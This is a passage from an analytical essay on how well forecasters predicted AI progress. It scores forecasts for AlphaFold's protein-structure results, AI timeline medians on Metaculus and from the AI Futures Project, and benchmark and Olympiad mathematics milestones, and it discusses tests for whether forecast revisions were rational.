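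After the announcement, the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He may well be right, but his remark doesn't include a forecast that can be scored.

### What the trend would have predicted

Because there are so few forecasts, a simple extrapolation to 2020 is a useful comparison. Suppose the best team's median score on the hardest targets rose 18 points, from 40 in 2016 to 58 in 2018. If that was 1.8 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 10 points per contest.

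| Data up to | Assumption | Forecast for 2020 | Points below the actual 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | no further progress | 40 | 47 |
| 2016 | average pace since 2012 (10 points per contest) | 60 | 27 |
| 2018 | average pace since 2012 (about 13 points per contest) | 71 | 16 |
| 2018 | another gain of 18 points | 76 | 11 |

These are reconstructions, and the 1.8 is only approximate here because AlQuraishi calculated it from mean scores, not medians. He warned readers to treat his estimate of the pace very skeptically because it rested on three contests.

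Every forecast in the table is too low, and the choice of starting point matters about as much as the two extra years of data. AlQuraishi judged the gain from 2014 to 2016 to be about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold 1's. An analyst in 2016 who extrapolated from that gain alone would also have forecast about 76 for 2020, but only by ignoring a decade of almost no improvement. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether 2016 was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

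Because the scale ends at 100, a careful analyst might have worked in log-odds instead. Repeating the 2018 gain in log-odds gives 74, a slightly worse forecast than the straight line gives. The 2020 gain was more than twice the 2018 gain in log-odds. A forecaster who based a credible interval on the size of past gains would probably have made it too narrow, since no earlier gain had been close to 29 points.

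AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 was a bigger advance than AlexNet's 2012 victory in image recognition, to which it was often compared. He likened it to reaching 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012.

### Was the problem solved?

CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". Predictions for about two thirds of the targets had scored above 90. The laboratory measurements may have lowered some of the other scores. AlphaFold 2 had only five predictions below 70, and AlQuraishi found that two were for proteins measured by a method that often captures floppy molecules. The other three were for parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring parts can change each other's shape. For one target, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better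 than the laboratory's own structure did.

Critics objected that AlphaFold 2 needs a library of related sequences, while a real protein folds without one, and that predicting a protein's shape doesn't explain how it reaches that shape. Lupas and colleagues dismissed both points as largely semantic where the final shape is concerned. But they agreed that "protein folding" also covers the path a chain takes as it folds and how it changes when it interacts with other molecules, and AlphaFold 2 addressed neither. AlQuraishi called the result a solution because he thought most of the remaining cases had become engineering problems that competent people would know how to attack. He excluded the folding process itself, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

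People would have disputed whether a forecast that "AI will solve protein folding by 2020" had come true, but not whether a forecast of a median GDT above 90 at that year's CASP had.

### What stayed hard

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 contest, reports that scores for single proteins improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. The remaining differences between predicted and experimental structures are mostly experimental error, so scores have little room to rise.

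Some single proteins are still difficult to predict, mainly those with few known relatives. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (2025) compared AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on 12 proteins from the 2024 contest. The structures each program ranked first scored an average of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.8 for AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3's average rose to 87.0 when the best of its five attempts was counted, because it often did not rank its best structure first.

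Predictions of complexes, in which several proteins fit together, improved faster. Progress was small in 2020, but AlQuraishi predicted that moving from single proteins to complexes would be easier than solving single proteins had been. The accuracy of predicted contact surfaces almost doubled in 2022, according to CASP, which supports his prediction. The problem is not fully solved, though, and complexes between antibodies and their targets remain especially hard to predict.

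The structure of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, has been much harder to predict. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so networks have less data to train on. In the 2024 contest, accurate RNA predictions still depended mostly on having a similar known structure.

Proteins that change shape are also hard to predict, because most training data show only one frozen state. AlQuraishi did not expect DeepMind to make a comparable advance on the folding process within five years. That period ended in December 2025 without one.

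### Promises about medicine

The title of CASP's press release said the result could "revolutionise" medical research, and MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) said it would help scientists design drugs and understand disease. Neither gave a date or a measure of success. AlQuraishi was more definite and thought AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of developing a new drug comes after the early stage where a protein's structure is useful. Chemists also need the structure of the protein with the drug attached, often accurate to within an ångström, but AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins on their own.

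His answer has held up so far. Biologists use AlphaFold routinely, and in 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a protein binds a small molecule, and *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition* (2026) lists the study of drugs and their targets among its uses. But no medicine on the market is known to have started from an AlphaFold prediction. New drugs commonly take ten years or more to reach patients, so the lack of one after six years is evidence against promises of quick benefits but is little evidence about the longer-term ones.

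## How AI timelines moved after GPT-3 and GPT-4

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some broad level of ability, such as doing nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Many timelines moved earlier by decades between 2020 and 2023, while OpenAI was releasing the language models GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). The forecasted events have not happened yet, so nobody knows whether the old or the new dates are closer. We can still check whether the forecasters revised their dates as a careful forecaster would.

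### The two Metaculus questions

The best public record comes from two questions that opened on Metaculus in 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January and asked when someone would announce such a system. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test, solve SAT mathematics problems from a picture, interpret ambiguous sentences and explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it has to be able to explain what it is doing.

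A harder question on "general AI" followed in August. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its conditions, which require one system to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, with judges who ask questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a benchmark of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each
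- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer

A demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question. Some summaries wrongly describe the model car as a Lego set or a full-sized car, which would be a very different test.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
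|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, before GPT-3 | 2050–55 | not yet open |
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 19 April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023, just after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
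| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The medians up to 2023 come from written accounts by Alexander, The Decoder (*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*), Greg Colbourn (in a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, 2022), and Hadshar (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023). The later medians come from stored copies of the Metaculus pages.

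The forecast date for the weak question fell by about twenty years after GPT-3 and then rose by fifteen. A lasting drop came in April 2022, when the date reached 2033 and soon afterwards 2029, according to New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). Most commenters attributed this drop to PaLM, a Google language model that used much the same methods as GPT-3 but more computation. Its results matched what earlier research on larger models had predicted. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

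Alexander thought neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected the weak question much, and its median moved by only two or three years between October 2022 and the weeks after GPT-4. But the harder question's median moved by eight or nine years in the same period. None of these medians was recorded between the two releases, so we can't tell how much each release contributed.

The answers to these two questions also fit poorly with the answers to a third, on how long superintelligence will take to arrive after weakly general AI. In October 2026 the median answer to the third question was 28 months, but the medians for the other two were 38 months apart. A superintelligent AI could presumably meet the conditions for general AI, so it should not arrive before general AI does. However, far fewer people answered the third question, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median wait.

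### Cotra and Hinton

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a model for the foundation Open Philanthropy to forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with roughly the human brain's computing power, and when someone could afford it. The model's median forecast was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031, according to Epoch AI.

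Two years later she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Alexander counts four reasons. He attributes one and a half to language models impressing her more than expected, and another one and a half to corrections to her forecasting model, including a 2020 estimate of computing costs that had been too high. The last was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the ten-year move came from a change in what she was forecasting.

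In May 2023, as he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He gave no probability for either range.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

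| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the delay in 2025 by comparing Kokotajlo's earlier *most likely* year, 2027, with his new *median*. His median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* stated at the time. It was later than his most likely year because his distribution had a long tail of late dates.

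These forecasts moved to later dates during 2025. Kokotajlo moved his in February, persuaded by an argument that AI with good benchmark scores still has a series of gaps to close before it can do the real work. Lifland moved his in July, after he corrected errors in the group's model and saw evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December the group released a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The new model assumed less AI-driven speedup of AI research before that point than the old one did.

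By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to coding agents, which had improved faster than the group expected. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

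The November update was much bigger. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

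Their simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also took the METR findings seriously, though she had seen only the redacted public report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many other people who revised their dates that month and many who were sceptical.

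### Why a revision is not a score

A revision shows how much a forecast differs from a later one by the same person or group, but scoring the forecast requires an outcome. If weakly general AI arrives in 2045, the Metaculus median of October 2021 will have been more accurate than every later one. In 2023, Alexander wrote that the median from three years earlier was 25 years off if the newer one was right.

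One of these median dates has already passed. Just after GPT-4's release, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026. The question was still open in late October 2026, so the forecast was at least nine months too early. This is weak evidence that forecasters expected AI progress too soon, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's medians come too early half the time.

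The AI Futures Project's miss is more informative. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR is right, the group badly underestimated the speed-up only three months ahead. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the size of the miss is uncertain.

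### The test for predictable movement

Forecasts can be tested before the event happens by checking whether their probabilities change predictably. A rational forecaster should not expect her probability to move in a known direction, because today's probability has to equal the average of the ones she might hold tomorrow.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some AI milestone will arrive by 2035. A major model is due next year. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be impressive, which would raise her forecast to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will be ordinary, which would lower it to 10%. The average of her possible future forecasts is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which matches her current forecast, so she is consistent. If she expected her forecast to average 35% next year, she would already have reason to give 35% and should do so now.

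The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event and to the mean arrival date, but not to the median date, which is what most forecasters publish. If a milestone has a steady 10% chance of arriving each year, the mean wait is ten years. There is a 10% chance that it arrives in the first year and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which moves the mean date a year later, so the average over both outcomes is still ten years: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10. The median date also moves later as time passes, as in the milestone surveys, but only by about a year per year. That can't explain why the forecast on the weak Metaculus question moved 15 years later in the 14 months to October 2021, or any move to an earlier date.

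Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction about 6% of the time. If a biased forecaster took in news too slowly, so that 80% of moves went the same way, five in a row would happen about 33% of the time. Under these assumptions, a reader's initial 20% suspicion of bias would rise to about 57%.

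That is well short of proof, because a rational forecaster can produce the same run. Suppose each revision has an 80% chance of being one year earlier and a 20% chance of being four years later. The average move is zero, yet five early moves in a row would again happen about 33% of the time. We would need a much longer record, one that shows how large the reversals are, to tell this forecaster from the biased one. Lifland's next two revisions each made his forecast two years later.

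The number of forecasters who changed their timelines isn't very informative, because Cotra, Hinton, Lifland and the Metaculus users were all watching the same few models. One real surprise would have changed all their forecasts together.

Extrapolating from past revisions has also worked badly. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), a reader fitted a line to the median forecasts for general AI and found that the predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year. At that rate, the predicted date would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since 2022 put that match on 31 October 2023.

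Too much movement back and forth is also a warning sign. For a rational forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squares of the changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1−*p*) by the time the question is settled. Starting from 20%, that is 0.16. A single jump to 50% and back adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so someone who often does this is overreacting to news. Forecasts on the weak Metaculus question swung back and forth like this in 2020 and 2021, but the published medians don't give the probabilities needed to calculate the size of the swing.

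### Evidence or excitement

The case that forecasters learned from evidence is strongest for 2022. Before PaLM, people could only guess that more computation would keep improving language models, and one Metaculus user explained that even predictable results "still remove uncertainty". In July 2022, Lifland brought his median forecast ten years closer because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Kokotajlo explained the timing differently, suggesting that people often change their minds by thinking the arguments through, and that a dramatic release prompts them to do so.

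Later progress also suggests that forecasters were right to move their dates earlier. Todd found that his March 2025 projections for the end of 2026 had been too slow, although many readers had accused him of believing company hype.

The argument that excitement moved the forecasts rests mainly on the lengthening of timelines after GPT-3. Alexander could find almost no reason for it, and Gwern, commenting on Leong's post, recalled that evidence throughout 2021 steadily supported the view that larger models would keep improving. The lengthening was probably a mistake if forecasters were right to shorten their timelines later.

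The group of forecasters was also changing. A commenter noted in April 2022 that the number of forecasters on the weak question had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers had given early dates, the median would have moved to the old group's 38th percentile without anyone changing their mind. The real effect could have been larger, because recent forecasts count for more.

Publicity alone is a poor explanation, though. ChatGPT was by far the most famous of these releases, but the forecast for the weak question fell most steeply after a technical paper that few people outside the field read.

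Loose definitions affected individuals' forecasts more than those on Metaculus, which had written conditions. Kokotajlo's recorded medians refer at different times to a "point of no return", to the automation of 99% of remote jobs and to AGI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to assume in its forecasts that development would proceed as fast as technically feasible, which can only make dates earlier for forecasters who had been allowing for a slowdown.

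Forecasts can depend heavily on how advanced AI is defined. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 XPT tournament gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, using criteria close to those of Metaculus' general AI question but with a video game task instead of the model car task. Soon afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly.

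## Competition mathematics, from the MATH benchmark to Olympiad gold

Forecasters published many probabilities about competition mathematics before the results came in, which hardly anyone had done for protein structure. Most forecasters expected far too little progress. In August 2021, a paid forecasting crowd expected the best AI system to solve about an eighth of a set of contest problems by the following June, but it solved half. In July 2025, two AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The superforecasters in the XPT had given this a 2.3% chance.

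### The MATH benchmark and Steinhardt's contest

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. One of the easier ones is to find how many different pairs a boy could pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because he can pick two different colours in six ways and two yellows in one. Only the final answer counts, so good reasoning with a slip at the end scores nothing.

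When Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and others released the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. The team estimated that if models kept improving through size alone, at the rate seen so far, reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². At least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

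Participants in Steinhardt's Hypermind contest forecast the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The other benchmarks were MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects; Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what a person is doing to an object in a short video; and a test using small pictures that researchers alter slightly to fool a network. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was only about $20 per participant per question.

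| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.94 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.44 too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.12 too low |
| Resistance to altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.18 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of them about 5% of the time.

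The size of the MATH error depended heavily on when Google announced the 50.3% score, which came from a model called Minerva. The announcement came on the day the question closed. Had it come a day later, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The crowd had also predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Those forecasts would still have been poor, because Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early.

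Hypermind's software limited the standard deviation of a forecast, so participants could not always enter a distribution as wide as they wanted. This may have made their intervals look worse than their real beliefs. Eli Lifland, a participant, complained about the limit at the time. He later estimated a 40% chance that a wider MMLU forecast would have put the result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

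Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They used different software, which didn't limit the shape of the distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022, an error that low pay and awkward software can't explain.

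Steinhardt expected even slower progress than the Hypermind crowd. In 2021 he was surprised that the crowd predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and wrote that he was not sure the top of his own range would have included that score. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but this is a guess because none is known to have published a forecast.

Such a jump had a precedent in LAMBADA, an earlier test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A forecaster who had considered how scores on new benchmarks generally change might have thought a high score on MATH more likely, as researchers had tried only a few models on it.

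### How Minerva reached 50%

Google built Minerva from PaLM, the language model that had helped bring forward the Metaculus dates for weakly general AI that spring. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) breaks down the improvement. Google trained PaLM further on mathematical and technical text, about 5% as much as the original training data, and kept the formulas that earlier programs for collecting web pages had often discarded.

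Minerva also wrote out its working before answering. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on one set of school arithmetic problems and by 5 to 25 points on other tasks. The method became common only in 2022, after the Hypermind crowd made its forecasts.

The last part was a vote, in which Minerva attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer as the final one. Suppose it gets a problem right in 30% of attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up in more than 10%. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost certainly win the vote, even though any single attempt would probably fail. Voting doesn't help when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

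The vote added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast. Size made less difference. The largest version, with 540 billion weights, scored only 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion.

### Forecasts made after Minerva

In July 2022 Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting the best scores for June 2023. Extending the trend on MATH in a straight line gave 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace, which gave 71%. He then listed possible specific improvements, such as a better way to choose among Minerva's attempts, and estimated a total gain of 21 points, which also gave 71%. He moved his median to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%.

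For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that two existing models were good at different subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5% but got only 54.9% on science and mathematics, which make up a third of the test. Minerva got 75.0% on that third. A model that combined their strengths would gain a third of the 20-point difference, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. Steinhardt allowed for further progress and gave a median forecast of 82%. The Hypermind median was 72.5%, lower than the combined model's score would have been.

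The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that they fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. He had therefore slightly overestimated the MATH result and underestimated the MMLU result, though two results are too few to judge his calibration.

He also checked the reasoning behind his forecast. He had correctly expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to help, but had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. A better way of choosing among attempts, which he had listed as the biggest possible gain, added about ten points to the MATH score. The contest rules excluded that result because the researchers had trained on forbidden data. If it had counted, the score would have been above his median instead of below it.

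Steinhardt ranked the groups that had made forecasts in 2022, putting the Metaculus crowd level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and the Hypermind crowd. He was judging his own forecasts, and he had the final say on how the MATH questions resolved. His ranking of the two XPT groups was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so he compared their forecasts for 2024 with those Metaculus users made a year later. The Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%.

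The Metaculus crowd then became too optimistic for a while. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%. The actual result was 69.6%, just below the lower quartile of 70.7%. Over a longer period, the crowd was again too cautious.

| Date | Hypermind forecast (2021) | Metaculus forecast (2022) | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
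| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The last score comes from a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed on 1 January 2025. The Metaculus forecast of 88% for June 2025 was seven points below what the best system had already scored six months earlier, and it allowed for more than twice as many wrong answers. By then the best systems scored so high that MATH could barely distinguish between them.

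People also disagreed about which scores should count. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3%. One of the benchmark's creators objected, in a comment on Steinhardt's article, that contestants may not use calculators and that a short script can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. Others pointed out that the Metaculus question did not seem to rule out running code. A forecaster who correctly predicted what AI systems would do could therefore still lose points because of an unstated rule about tools.

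### Forecasts of Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, spread over two sessions of four and a half hours. Contestants have to write proofs, so a correct final answer earns little by itself. In 2019 researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal. The rules required the AI to receive the problems and write its proofs in a formal language, in which a computer can check every step, and its developers to make it open-source before the contest began.

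In March 2021, Metaculus opened a question on when an AI would win an Olympiad gold. The median forecast was about ten years away before Minerva and about seven years away just afterwards, or around 2029. Two later, undated copies of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) give April 2026 and August 2026. The question requires the developers to release the system, so these dates may be later than the crowd expected for the capability itself.

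In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued over whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, were looking for a prediction they disagreed on because of their views of AI progress and could settle soon. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts for the Olympiad. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

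Christiano had started lower and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. An AI would have four yearly attempts, and in some years several problems suit machines. He gave an AI about a 20% chance of a bronze or silver, but only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years, because he thought such problems needed ideas that would be hard for machines to find.

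Some readers thought both men were too pessimistic about gold. One, who had judged a similar but harder contest, said existing algebra software should be able to solve most Olympiad geometry problems once somebody had translated them into equations. He also thought there was a more than 50% chance that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems (about counting and arrangements) by 2024. Another reader gave gold a 30% chance, calling the figure an intuition.

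The two men agreed that the winner would gain "epistemic credit" instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, which means that someone who had trusted them equally should trust him twice as much as Christiano. If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. The payoffs were uneven because an observer learns more from a surprising event than from an expected one. But both had thought gold unlikely, and neither had studied the question for long. Several readers thought doubling anyone's credibility over this was excessive, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

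He said in advance how an Olympiad gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder for a forecaster to dismiss the result later.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into a formal language before the systems began, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

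AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Epoch AI judged that it had done so by brute force and that all AI systems up to then had lacked creativity. Epoch AI also warned that a medal is an unreliable measure, because the threshold depends on how human contestants do, and different problems are hard for people and for AI.

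A year later, language models reached gold level without formal proofs. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental model. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with the same time limits as the students and no internet or other tools. Two days later Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result from a version of Gemini. Each system solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

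Christiano was wrong about the medal and accepted that Yudkowsky had won. But he had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by the end of 2025, and so far as anyone knows, none did. Under the rule he had written for choosing that problem, the hardest in 2025 was problem 6, which neither system solved. In 2024 it was problem 3, because that problem was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof had failed to solve problem 3.

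*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued afterwards that METR's time-horizon measurements had made the result foreseeable. The calculation starts from a horizon of 20 minutes and doubles it three times, to 160 minutes. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so a model with that horizon might well win gold. A commenter replied that "was predictable" is a suspicious phrase when nobody is shown to have made the prediction. The method also assumes that a horizon measured mainly on software tasks carries over to mathematical proofs.

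In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the most recent Olympiad. In 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems, and forecasters could no longer learn much about the best systems from an Olympiad medal.

### Which proofs counted

Who could claim success depended heavily on the kind of proof required. Formal proofs are easy to check, but somebody has to translate the problem into a formal language first, and a poor translation can change its difficulty. Proofs in ordinary language avoid this step but need qualified graders. OpenAI recruited former Olympiad medallists to grade its proofs, while Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the contest's official graders.

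The 2025 results did not satisfy the original Grand Challenge, because the proofs were not formal and neither company had released its system before the contest. The prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* accepted both formal and ordinary-language proofs but kept the human time limit. A forecast of gold under the market's rules came true in July 2025.

Requiring formal proofs would have delayed the milestone by only days, since the American company Harmonic announced formal proofs of five of the six problems later in July 2025. The first strong open system took until November 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2. It also solved five of the 2025 problems, but by then the solutions had been public for months. If that result counts, the two later Metaculus medians for an open-source gold were about five and nine months too late.

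Christiano and Yudkowsky had foreseen some of this. Yudkowsky called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and wanted to forecast the technical capability instead. They left the deadline somewhat unclear, since both had at one point referred to the end of 2025. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for it to be settled by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. OpenAI's result met either deadline. Manifold users raised the market's probability to 93% after the announcement, and it later resolved to yes.

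### How the XPT groups did

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, gives the best comparison between superforecasters and experts. Each group made up about half of the participants. Participants first forecast alone and then discussed their forecasts with others in their own group. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the last each team read another team's arguments.

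Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded arguments that improved other people's forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much on the long-run risks that most divided them.

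By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes, as published by the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
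| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

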